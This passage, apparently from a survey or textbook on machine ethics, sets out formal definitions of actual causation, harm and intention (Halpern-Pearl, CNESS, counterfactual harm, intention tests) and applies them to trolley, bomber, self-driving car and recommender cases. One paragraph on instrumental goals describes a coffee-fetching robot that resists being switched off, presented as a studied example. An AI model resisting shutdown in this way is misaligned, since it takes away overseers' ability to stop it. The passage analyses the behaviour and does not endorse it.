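However, the plain NESS test finds too many causes. If the trainee does not shoot, that failure is a direct NESS cause of the supervisor's shot, which is a direct NESS cause of the death. The trainee would then cause the death whether or not they shot. The counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, also requires that some alternative act would not have caused the same outcome along the same path or any part of it. When the trainee shoots, the path to the death is direct, while the alternative leads to it only through the supervisor, so the shot is a cause. When the trainee does not shoot, the path runs through the supervisor. Shooting would have caused the death directly,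 and a direct path counts as part of any longer one, so the failure to shoot is not a cause.

The boat case has the same equations as the trainee case, so CNESS also implies that the throw overboard causes the death. CNESS and the Halpern-Pearl definition disagree in other cases. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Beckers uses two cases to argue against the Halpern-Pearl definition.

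One example changes the story of the prisoner so that C fires if and only if B does not (C = ¬B). A still loads a gun that nobody fires. If A had not loaded it and B had pulled the trigger, C would not have fired and the prisoner would have lived. Changing either fact alone does not save the prisoner, so A's loading and B's not shooting together satisfy the Halpern-Pearl definition, and A's loading is part of a cause. Beckers finds this unacceptable because C's decision rule should make no difference to A's causal role. CNESS avoids the result because the only sufficient set that needs A's loading also needs B to shoot, which did not happen.

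In the other case, from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once. Let D be the leader's shot and X a member's, with X = D and the death given by Y = X ∨ D. The death depends on D, because without the leader nobody shoots. It does not depend on X by itself, and AC3 rules out combining X with D when D suffices by itself. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the leader's shot is therefore a cause of the death but the member's is not. Under CNESS, both shots are causes. This case is the more worrying one for machine ethics, since many artificial agents exist to carry out instructions.

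A defender could draw a reply to each from Halpern's 2015 paper. In one of its examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the antidote and the absence of poison jointly count as a cause of survival. Halpern finds this not so unreasonable, and suggests considerations of normality for anyone who disagrees. A defender could treat A's loading in the same way. For the gang, the modeller could add variables for how the victim died: from the leader's bullet only, from the member's only, or from both. Halpern does this for the forest fire, and the lightning and the match then become causes rather than parts of a cause. This also works in the gang model, because the death depends on the member's shot if we hold fixed that the victim did not die from the leader's bullet only. But the reply succeeds only if the modeller thinks of adding those variables.

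### An unsettled definition

The rival definitions of causation are more closely related than these cases suggest. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) combines six ways of defining a sufficient set with two ways of defining a necessary element. One of the twelve resulting definitions is equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, though Beckers prefers another. Beckers also argues that researchers cannot use examples to settle which definition is right, because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them differ.

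There is still considerable disagreement about actual causation, as Liu and Belle (2025) note in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*. They offer a simpler counterfactual definition for sequences of actions, but do not claim it is better than the others. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) adopt Halpern's 2015 definition, one of several proposals, partly because it is clearer and takes less computation than the original. They present the first procedure guaranteed to find every actual cause in a given model. In the bottle example, it finds two causes, Suzy's throw and her rock hitting the bottle.

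These definitions assume that the context determines everything that happens. Suppose instead that Billy hits nine times out of ten, purely by chance. If he never threw, there may be no fact about whether he would have hit, and then the but-for test has no definite answer. The Halpern-Pearl argument still works for Suzy, because it holds fixed only that Billy did not throw. In other cases, the modeller can treat the chance event as a hidden background variable, or use a nondeterministic model, whose equations may allow several outcomes from the same causes. Woydt and colleagues list both kinds of extension to the Halpern-Pearl approach.

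Another difficulty is deciding how much luck carries over from the actual world to the imagined one. In a structural causal model all of it does, because the background variables keep their values. The theory in *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) lets the modeller choose anything from complete independence between the two worlds to complete sharing. In one example, a student skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Whether the student would have passed if forced to attend may depend on whether the imagined student has the same luck in the exam. The theory does not define actual causation, but anyone applying a counterfactual definition of it to chance events would have to make the same choice.

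A pluralist would give up looking for a single definition and use different ones for different purposes. Halpern partly agrees, writing that there is no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, only that it is useful. Pluralism seems sensible in the boat case. "Do not make anyone die who would otherwise have lived" and "do not bring about anyone's death" are both intelligible rules, and whoever writes the rule can say which one they mean. Pluralism is less helpful with the obedient gang, because the Halpern-Pearl and CNESS definitions seem intended to capture the same notion, and one of them does not count a man who shot the victim as a cause.

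### Causing a bad outcome and harming someone

A rule against harming people differs slightly from a rule against causing bad outcomes. The counterfactual comparative account, a widely held view, says that an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This account has the same problem with preemption as the but-for test. It also implies that every failure to help is a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him.

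Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with both problems by adding a default, which is a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if the first two of these conditions hold, and strictly harms them if all three do:

1. **H1.** The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. **H2.** The act, rather than some alternative, causes this outcome rather than a better one, by the Halpern-Pearl definition.
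3. **H3.** Under that alternative, the person would in fact have been at least as well off.

Robin has no claim to golf clubs, so his default is not having them, and H1 fails. If the default for the biggest person on the boat is being alive, throwing that person overboard is a strict harm, because death is worse than the default, the throw causes it, and the person would have been no worse off without the throw. Beckers and colleagues take the same view of a military drone that bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants rebels were about to kill anyway.

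H3 matters when the alternative is worse. In the main example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. The system's standard allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence instead and injures him. Let the outcome be worth 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence, and 0 if he hits the other car. Steering into the fence harms Bob, because he would have been unhurt if the car had not steered into it and we hold fixed that he did not hit the other car. But it does not strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have led to the worse crash. Bob replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If the modeller adds "alert Bob" as a third option and accepts his claim, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict therefore depends on which options the modeller includes, and the definition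 has no rule for deciding whose list is right.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default level of well-being. The harm is the amount by which the person would have been better off under the default action, or zero if they would not have been:

harm = max(0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome))

When the outcome under the default is uncertain, they average over the possibilities, given what actually happened. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent recovery rate, but with no treatment as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills 10 patients in every 100 who would otherwise have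 lived. A decision-maker can account for this by subtracting the expected harm multiplied by λ, the weight it gives to avoiding harm. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

The two groups have criticized each other's defaults. Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can never be harmful by Richens and colleagues' measure. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction, the natural default is what the doctor did, so the measure puts the harm at zero. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that anyone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no treatment.

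They respond with a counterexample in which a soldier is drowning and an officer on the bank can attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot the soldier if the officer doesn't. The officer does nothing, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier under the definition of Beckers and colleagues. Yet the officer could not have saved him. Replacing the Halpern-Pearl definition with CNESS would not help, because the officer's inaction is also a cause under CNESS. This is a strong objection to treating every cause of a bad outcome as a harm.

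In another case, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve takes pity on him and replaces the full amount. If the default is what Bob started with, H1 fails because he ends up with the same amount, so the theft did not harm him. To count the theft as a harm, the modeller would have to set the default above what Bob ever had.

Neither group offers a general method for choosing the default, and both regard the freedom to choose as an advantage. That freedom helps to locate disagreements. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, who can reasonably expect one, but only fails to benefit a waiter in much of Europe. When a hospital's software misses an operable tumour, the patient's family may compare the outcome with what a human doctor would have achieved, while the hospital may compare it with what its overall policy could have achieved.

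But the choice of default can also settle the moral question in advance. In the ordinary trolley case, leaving the five to die harms nobody if the default action is to do nothing, but it harms all of them if the default for each is being alive. The equation for refraining raised the same dispute over killing and letting die.

Richens and colleagues also let the modeller choose whether to count all the effects of an act or only those along certain causal paths. With refraining as the default, the total harm to the person thrown overboard is zero, since that person would have died in the sinking anyway. If we ignore the effect through the sinking, the direct harm is one life.

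They argue for using different measures of harm in different cases, and compare two cases with identical equations. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob just before Eve would have stolen two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. They measure direct harm for the theft, so Alice harmed Bob, and total harm for the shooting, so she did not. Their reason is that Alice fired precisely because of the effect on what Eve would do. The crew also made the throw because of its effect on the sinking, although to save the other three and not for the victim's sake. The equations don't represent why anyone acted, so on this approach the modeller may need to know the agent's intention before deciding whether there was any harm.

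## Deciding which outcomes the agent intends

In HERA, the modeller lists the agent's intentions. Other researchers derive them from the agent's beliefs and preferences with a counterfactual test. An agent intends an outcome of its action if it would no longer have a reason to prefer that action were the outcome certain to happen anyway. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. She would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

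### The test applied to the trolley

Suppose the bystander in the ordinary trolley case assigns a utility of −5 to the deaths of the five, −1 to the death of the one, and −0.1 to the effort of pulling the lever. Pulling gives −1 − 0.1 = −1.1 and refraining gives −5, so the bystander pulls. To test whether the bystander intends an outcome, we fix that outcome at the value it has when the bystander pulls, then calculate the utility of refraining.

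| Outcome held fixed | Value of refraining | Compared with pulling (−1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | Worse |
| The five are safe | 0 | Better |
| The one dies | −6 | Worse |

If the five were safe anyway, the bystander would rather leave the lever alone, so the bystander intends their safety. If the one were going to die anyway, the bystander would have even more reason to pull the lever, so the bystander does not intend his death.

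The result differs in the two-equation model of the footbridge, where the five live only if the man dies. If his death were certain anyway, refraining would give −1, better than the −1.1 for pushing, so an agent who pushes him intends his death.

Three definitions turn this idea into something a program can compute, and each corrects a fault in the one before.

### Removing nodes from an influence diagram

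In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, represented the agent's choice as an influence diagram. This is a causal graph with extra nodes for decisions and utilities, from which one can compute the agent's best policy. A policy is a rule that sets every decision in the diagram. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the policy with the highest expected utility.
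2. Find the best foreseen outcome under that policy, which is the complete outcome with the highest product of utility and probability.
3. Look for the smallest sets of nodes whose removal would change the best policy. The agent intends the values that those nodes have in the best foreseen outcome.

In the ordinary trolley case, the agent would still throw the switch if the nodes for the man on the side track were removed, but would have no reason to throw it if the nodes for the five were removed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add a small penalty for departing from the default, so an agent with no reason to act leaves the switch alone.

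The diagram can also include later decisions. In one case, the trolley is heading for one person, the side track has five people on it, and a second switch can divert the trolley from the side track to an empty one. Throwing the first switch sends the trolley towards the five, but an agent who maximizes utility also plans to throw the second, so the agent intends to throw both switches and save everyone.

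It is not entirely clear what removing a node means. If we delete the node for whether the trolley hits the five, the node for whether they die still has to get its value from somewhere. Ashton (2021) finds the wording ambiguous and, in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, rewrites the test so that each node in turn may take any value except the one the agent foresaw. But testing one node at a time can miss intended outcomes. Suppose someone blows up their own plane to collect on two insurance policies, either of which would be reason enough to do it. Blocking either payout alone does not change the plan, so neither counts as intended.

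The formula for the best foreseen outcome also depends on where the modeller puts zero on the utility scale. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues score the survival of the five as +5, and the formula works with that score. With the utilities in the table above, however, every possible outcome of pulling has a negative score. The formula would therefore select an impossible outcome, which scores 0 because its utility is multiplied by a probability of 0.

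### Guaranteeing the outcome instead

Halpern's 2018 definition avoids both difficulties by using interventions. Nothing is deleted; the outcome variables simply keep the values that the chosen action would give them, while the agent does something else. Let a be the chosen action and EU its expected utility. The agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing a if there is a set O′ that contains O and satisfies two conditions:

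1. For some alternative a′ in a reference set, EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with O′ fixed as it would be under a).
2. No smaller part of O′ satisfies condition 1.

The definition allows a larger set O′ because people often act for several reasons. Louis, the bomber from Halpern's earlier example, plants his bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Suppose he wants both of them dead and assigns a utility of 50 to each death. If we ignore the risk of jail, planting the bomb gives him 100. If only Rufus were going to die anyway, refraining would give 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. The same holds if only Sibella were going to die anyway. If both were going to die anyway, refraining would also give 100. The two deaths together satisfy condition 1 and neither does alone, so Louis intends both.

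Condition 2 excludes side effects from the intended outcomes. Suppose Louis assigns 100 to Rufus's death and does not care whether Sibella dies. Fixing both deaths would still remove his reason to plant the bomb, but so would fixing Rufus's death alone. Sibella's death is not part of any minimal set, so Louis does not intend it.

### The reference set

The reference set contains the alternatives we compare with the chosen action. Halpern gives an example in which the obvious choice, every other available action, gives the wrong result. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school or clinic he supports at 1, and running a programme costs him 1. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, and programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics. He chooses programme 1, which is worth 8.

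| Guaranteed anyway | Value of programme 2 | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Five schools | 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Five schools and four clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set includes programme 2, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make Daniel switch, so he intends only to support schools. This is odd because he cares equally about clinics. If doing nothing is the only alternative in the reference set, it takes both guarantees to make him switch, so he intends to support both.

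In other cases, the choice of reference set depends on what we take for granted. Suppose a man can take a job that would impress his girlfriend, take another that pays the same and would please his parents, or not work. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend. If we compare this choice with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if we compare it with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

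A third example poses more of a problem for moral checks that use intention. An agent can save George, or save Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, and chooses George. The agent assigns a utility of 10 to each life saved, −10.5 to ruining the shoes and −1 to any rescue. If the choice is compared only with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. To get the result that the agent also intends to protect the shoes, Halpern adds the "moral" choice of saving Tom and Jim to the reference set. But a program that uses intentions to determine what is permissible should not require the modeller to decide what is moral first.

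### Fixing an outcome only in some contexts

Intending to affect a variable is different from intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation fails. Halpern therefore adds a definition under which an agent intends to bring about a particular value if the agent intends to affect the variable, considers that value possible, and assigns no higher expected utility to any other value possible under the action.

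This requirement is too strict, and Halpern concedes part of the problem. The requirement implies that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, although it is more natural to say that they hope to win it, and they would be happy with a smaller prize.

Ward and colleagues identify a more serious fault in Halpern's definition. In their example, a recommender system chooses between comedy, drama and addictive content, and gets utility when the user watches. It shows addictive content, which every user watches. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot influence. Suppose the recommender gets a utility of 2 from a sleeping user, 1 from a user who watches while awake, and 0 from a user who switches off. A sleeping user is then the best possible outcome, so on Halpern's definition the recommender intends only that outcome. It does not intend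 users to watch while awake, even though it shows addictive content to get them to do so.

Ward and colleagues solve this with contextual interventions, which fix a variable in some contexts and leave its equation unchanged in the others. The minimality condition now covers the contexts as well as the variables. Suppose a tenth of users fall asleep, and compare the addictive policy with one that always shows users the genre they dislike. The addictive policy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the alternative is worth 0.2. If we guarantee that awake users watch, the alternative also becomes worth 1.1. Guaranteeing that sleeping users watch adds nothing, so minimality excludes the contexts where the user is asleep. The recommender therefore intends users to watch while awake, but does not intend them to fall asleep.

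### Intention, causation and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its subjective causal model, which represents the agent's beliefs. The decision need not cause the outcome in reality. Someone who casts a spell to kill a neighbour intends the death, because the spell works in their subjective model. The converse is false, since a bystander who pulls the lever in the trolley problem causes a death without intending it.

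They also derive the corollary that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same whatever the agent did. This gives a sensible result for the overloaded boat, where the biggest person dies whether or not the crew acts. The crew does not intend the death, even though throwing the person overboard causes it under the Halpern-Pearl definition. The result for the trainee assassin is less comfortable. A trainee who shoots for the pay, knowing that the supervisor would otherwise fire, does not intend the victim's death. If the pay depends on whose bullet kills the victim, the modeller can add a variable for that, and the trainee then intends to be the killer.

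The corollary does not always hold. Suppose Suzy assigns a value of 10 to the bottle breaking and 10 to Billy not throwing, and knows that he will throw if she does not. Throwing is worth 20 to her and refraining is worth 10. Fixing either outcome alone leaves the value of refraining at 10, but fixing both raises it to 20. Under the definition, she therefore intends both outcomes, even though the bottle would have broken whatever she did. The theorem still holds because her throw is an actual cause of the bottle breaking.

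The theory also allows some intentions to be ruled out from the causal graph alone. An agent can intend an outcome only if some path of arrows runs from the decision through the outcome to one of the agent's utilities. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. If nothing Bob cares about depends on the car, no such path exists, and he cannot have intended to destroy it. When a path does exist, the agent would intend the outcome under some equations and probabilities, but not necessarily under the actual ones. In the trolley case, a path runs through the man's death because the bystander cares about it, so the model's numbers are needed to establish that the bystander does not intend it.

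The same graphical criterion applies to instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as steps towards something else. AI safety researchers have studied these goals extensively because a harmless final goal may give a system harmful instrumental ones. In Ward and colleagues' example, a robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If one of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so the robot intends each of them. An earlier formal concept, the instrumental control incentive, covers cases where an agent would gain or lose from controlling a variable through its decision. Intention is narrower because it concerns the agent's reasons for the policy it actually chose.

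### Sorting the outcomes

A program can use such a definition to divide an action's outcomes into those the agent intends, those it only foresees, and those it does not foresee. Suppose the trolley model has a separate variable for which track the trolley takes, and a workman nobody can see is asleep on the side track.

| Outcome of pulling | Expected? | Value of refraining, with this outcome fixed | Category |
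|---|---|---|---|
| The trolley takes the side track | Yes | −1 | Intended |
| The five survive | Yes | 0 | Intended |
| The man in view dies | Yes | −6 | Foreseen side effect |
| The hidden workman dies | No | Not in the agent's model | Unforeseen |

The test does not distinguish means from ends. To distinguish them, the program has to check whether an intended outcome has its own utility, like the survival of the five, or matters only because of what it leads to, like the trolley's route.

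The modeller also has to choose a probability threshold above which an outcome counts as foreseen. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use a single foreseen outcome. If an operation will probably cure a patient but has a 40 per cent chance of killing them, that outcome may be the cure, and the analysis then leaves out the death. In Halpern's framework, the agent considers any outcome with a probability above zero possible, which would make almost every accident foreseen. Neither approach seems right for a moral check.

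An example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why the agent's own model matters. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

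### Oblique intent

Criminal lawyers have a reason to reject this way of sorting outcomes. In a standard example that Ashton discusses, someone puts a bomb on their own plane to collect the insurance. If the payout is worth 100, an afternoon's shopping instead of the bombing is worth 1, and the passengers' deaths are worth some negative number k, then bombing gives 100 + k. If the payout were certain anyway, shopping would give 101, which is more than bombing gives, so the bomber intends the payout. If the deaths were certain anyway, shopping would give 1 + k, which is always less than 100 + k, so the deaths count as a side effect however little the bomber cares about the passengers.

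The law deals with this through oblique intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result and the defendant knew this. The American Model Penal Code has a similar category for people who act "knowingly". Ashton adds oblique intent to the counterfactual definitions by choosing a threshold C close to 1. An agent who intends one outcome also obliquely intends a separate side effect if either of these conditions holds:

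P(side effect, given the action) > C

P(side effect, given the action and the intended outcome) > C

The second condition matters when the plan will probably fail. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live. But the bomber gets the payout only if the plane explodes and kills them, so the bomber obliquely intends their deaths. Without this condition, people could avoid a murder charge by using unreliable bombs.

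Ashton's formulas have a gap because they do not require the action to cause the side effect. In one of Halpern's examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever cannot help five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's risk of death to 20 per cent. The five deaths are certain if the agent pulls the lever, so under Ashton's formulas the agent who pulls it obliquely intends them. Ashton's verbal definition in a companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), does require causation, and a programmer would need to add that requirement to the formulas.

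The companion paper lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent, drawn mostly from English criminal law. Ashton starts from the law because programmers are better protected if their definition resembles the one a court would use, and because computer scientists should not change the law by accident.

| Requirement | Legal reason |
|---|---|
| An intended result need not be likely | An assassin who hits a target from a great distance intended to do so, however poor the odds |
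| Intending an end includes intending the necessary means | A court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption still intended to corrupt an official |
| Intent does not depend on success | English law punishes attempts, even impossible ones |
| The agent's own beliefs decide what was foreseeable | Otherwise intent would be hard to distinguish from negligence |
| Near-certain side effects can count as intended | Otherwise the plane bomber could deny intending the deaths |

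Ward and colleagues argue that their definition meets Ashton's main requirements except the one about side effects, which they leave out because they are defining direct intent.

Ashton's own definition of direct intent conflicts with double effect because it allows an agent to have an "implicit aim" to produce a result if some available alternative was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this as a description of what courts do, since they cannot observe a defendant's intentions directly. But refraining is less likely to cause the man's death than pulling the lever, so the bystander would directly intend his death. Almost every foreseeable and avoidable side effect would also count as intended.

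Oblique intent also cannot be what "intend" means in the principle of double effect. A bystander who pulls the lever is virtually certain to kill the man on the side track and therefore obliquely intends his death, so the principle would forbid pulling the lever. Lawyers handle such cases with separate excuses. The legal scholar J. C. Smith described a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. Smith proposed that someone who acts to avoid a result cannot obliquely intend that result. A program that checks both criminal liability and double effect therefore needs two separate notions of intention.

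### Intention as commitment

Intention still has no agreed formal definition. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems calls the search for one "the road to hell". Intention is hard to define partly because the word covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes intending to do something in the future, the intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. The counterfactual definitions concern the intention with which someone acts.

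The American philosopher Donald Davidson at first explained that kind of intention in terms of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, which is broadly similar to the counterfactual definitions. He later accepted that this account left out intentions for the future. A person can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is not yet any action to explain. Most philosophers since then have treated intention as a mental state of its own.

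Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of this kind. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he argues that intentions should not be reduced to desires and beliefs, because we are "planning creatures" who often settle in advance what to do. In his planning theory (Bratman 1987), intentions are parts of partial plans, which organize what people do over time and with others. For example, someone who has decided to fly to Los Angeles tomorrow stops comparing destinations and starts working out how to get to the airport.

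Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned this idea into a logic for artificial agents. They treat an intention as a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until it achieves the goal, learns that the goal is impossible, or no longer has its original reason for pursuing it. Their logic reproduces the three roles that Bratman gives to intentions, which lead the agent to work out how to achieve its goal, to rule out conflicting plans, and to check whether it has succeeded and try again if it has not.

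These roles give another way to identify side effects. If the lever jams, a bystander who intends to save the five looks for another way to save them. If the man on the side track jumps clear, the bystander does not go after him. The man's death is therefore a side effect, which is also the result of the utility calculation. This test is close to Foot's comparison of the tram driver with the judge.

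When circumstances change, an agent who simply maximizes utility abandons a plan as soon as a slightly better option appears, whereas a committed agent does not keep reconsidering the plan. People seem to be more like the committed agent. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe a strong tendency to persist with chosen goals in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, and suggest that it can save mental effort and protect decisions from interference. Ward and colleagues include commitment by defining intention for a whole policy, which fixes the agent's later decisions too. This definition covers a plan the agent carries out unchanged, but it does not explain why the agent should resist reconsidering it.

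However, a logic of commitment does not provide the causal calculations needed for a moral check. Halpern objects that Cohen and Levesque's framework has no utilities and cannot express counterfactuals. A program could use the framework to reason about an agent whose goals are given, but not to work out from equations and preferences which outcomes motivated an action.

Causal models also handle a problem that arises in many logics of intention. *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025) describes a citizen who pays taxes to avoid prosecution, knowing that the monarch always spends the money on official ceremonies. Her taxes are paid exactly when they are spent on ceremonies, so many logics imply that if she intends to pay, she also intends the spending. In a causal model, we can set the spending to happen even though she does not pay. She would still face prosecution, so the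 spending gives her no reason to pay, and she does not intend it.

Another, harder example of theirs is a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50 per cent chance of losing them with it. He intends to have a 50 per cent chance of keeping them, but it seems wrong to say that he intends a 50 per cent chance of losing them. No intervention can separate the two, because they are the same fact under different descriptions. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that people intend only what they believe they control, and that the patient controls the reduction in risk but not the risk that remains. They therefore build a logic in which an agent can intend one of two equivalent statements without intending the other.

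### What utility maximization leaves out

All three counterfactual definitions assume that the agent chooses the best option available. Halpern acknowledges that real agents do not have complete utility functions, and that maximizing expected utility may not be the right rule. Ashton adds that the test requires assigning utilities to situations that make little sense. For example, to test whether the plane bomber intends the payout, we need to know how much the bomber would value an insurance payment for a plane that never exploded.

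Weakness of will causes a deeper problem. Suppose a smoker assigns 2 to the pleasure of a cigarette and −5 to the harm, and smokes anyway. Not smoking is already better than smoking before we fix any outcome, so the empty set satisfies condition 1 of Halpern's definition and no larger set can be minimal. By this definition, the smoker does not intend even the pleasure. The same happens if someone pushes the man off the footbridge in a rage, although on balance they would rather not. A program using the definition would classify the harm as unintended, though it could still forbid the push if it checked the means condition separately.

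Ties between policies have the same effect. The recommender could earn exactly as much by matching each user's taste as by showing addictive content. If the taste-matching policy is in the reference set, the recommender intends nothing by showing addictive content.

One reply is that the utilities should describe what the agent wants at the moment of acting, so that a person in a rage does prefer to push. This preserves the verdict, but it makes every voluntary action the best option by definition, so the model can no longer represent someone who acts against their own judgement. *Towards Responsible AI* takes the practical view that objections such as intending one thing while believing another to be better do not change how intentions guide action. That may be enough for predicting behaviour, but it is less satisfactory for a moral check, which has to start from some set of utilities.

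Habit causes the opposite error. On a day off, a commuter turns towards the office without thinking. The commuter has a parcel to collect from a shop beside the office, and collecting it would be the best use of the morning. The definition implies that the commuter turned in order to collect the parcel, although the thought of it did not influence the turn.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses a rival definition by the psychologists Quillien and German that avoids both errors. On their account, an agent intended an outcome if the agent's attitude towards the outcome caused it through the action. The person in a rage wanted the man to fall, and that wish caused the push, while the commuter's wish for the parcel did not cause the turn. Applying this definition requires a causal model of the agent's mind as well as the situation, but the trolley equations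 do not model the agent's mind.

The definition can give a strange result even for a perfectly rational agent, as Halpern shows with an example suggested by Sander Beckers. Studying for an exam gets a student good grades, which get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10, for a net gain of 19. If she were guaranteed the job but not the grades, not studying would give her only 10. If she were guaranteed the grades, she would get the job too, so not studying would give her 20. The grades alone are therefore a minimal set of outcomes whose guarantee would make not studying the better choice. By the definition, she intends to get good grades but does not intend to get a job, although she values them equally. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition gives the same answer.

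Halpern solves this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that the grades bring, and attaching the grades' value to that variable instead. The student now loses her reason to study if the job and the accomplishment are both fixed, but not if only one of them is, so she intends both. She also still intends the grades, because they lead to both. The two models describe the same student and differ only in how the modeller divides up what she wants.

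## Writing a moral principle as a formula and checking it

In its last step, HERA computes whether a principle's formula is true for a given option, which computer scientists call model checking. The principle permits the action if the formula is true and forbids it if the formula is false.

In the formulas, u(x) is the value of a fact x, and Bad(x) means that u(x) is negative. I(x) means that the agent intends x, and Causes(x, y) means that x is a but-for cause of y. The arrow → stands for "if … then".

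### Principles about acts and outcomes

The utilitarian principle compares totals. With u(w) for the total value of option w, it permits w if

u(w) ≥ u(w′) for every available option w′

The Pareto principle avoids adding up. Let G(w) be the set of good consequences that hold under w, and B(w) the set of bad ones. An option w′ dominates w if it keeps every good consequence of w, adds no bad ones, and improves on w in at least one respect:

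G(w) ⊆ G(w′) and B(w′) ⊆ B(w), with at least one of the two sets actually different

The principle permits any option that no other option dominates. In the trolley case, it permits both throwing the switch and refraining, because each results in the death of someone who would live under the other. It would also permit diverting a trolley away from one person and into five, because it does not consider how many people die.

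Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, give formulas for two more principles. Their do-no-harm principle permits an action a if

for every consequence c: Bad(c) → ¬Causes(a, c)

Harm may exist in the situation, but the action must not have caused it, so this principle forbids throwing the switch. The deontological principle is just ¬Bad(a), so it permits throwing the switch as long as the act itself has no negative value. Many textbooks present deontology as forbidding it. A modeller who agrees with them can give the act a negative value, but the verdict then comes mostly from that assigned value rather than from the principle.

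### Double effect in five conditions

Lindner and colleagues split Mangan's requirement about intention into two parts, which gives five conditions. The table applies these conditions to throwing the switch and to the care robot's lie, with the value of −1 assigned to Mr Smith's false belief.

| Condition | Formula | Throwing the switch | Telling the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act: it is good or neutral in itself | u(a) ≥ 0 | Holds (0) | Holds (0) |
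| Intention: the agent intends nothing bad | For every x: I(x) → u(x) ≥ 0 | Holds | Holds |
| Good aim: the agent intends something good | For some x: I(x) ∧ u(x) > 0 | Holds (the five live, +5) | Holds (health, +5) |
| Means: nothing bad causes anything good | For all x and y: ¬(Causes(x, y) ∧ u(x) < 0 ∧ u(y) > 0) | Holds | Fails |
| Proportion: what the act causes is good on balance | u(all that a causes) > 0 | Holds (−1 + 5 = 4) | Holds (−1 + 5 = 4) |

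To check the means condition for the switch, the program sets the variable for the one man's death to false and solves the equations again. The five still live, so his death did not cause their survival. For the lie, the program does the same with the variable for Mr Smith's false belief. Without that belief, he has no motivation, does no exercise and stays unhealthy, so the belief caused his good health.

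Lindner and colleagues define an action's direct consequences as variables, but the survival of the five is the negation of a variable. A program that applied this definition literally when checking the proportion condition would count only the one death, get −1, and forbid throwing the switch. To reach their verdict that throwing the switch is permissible, the program must also count negated variables.

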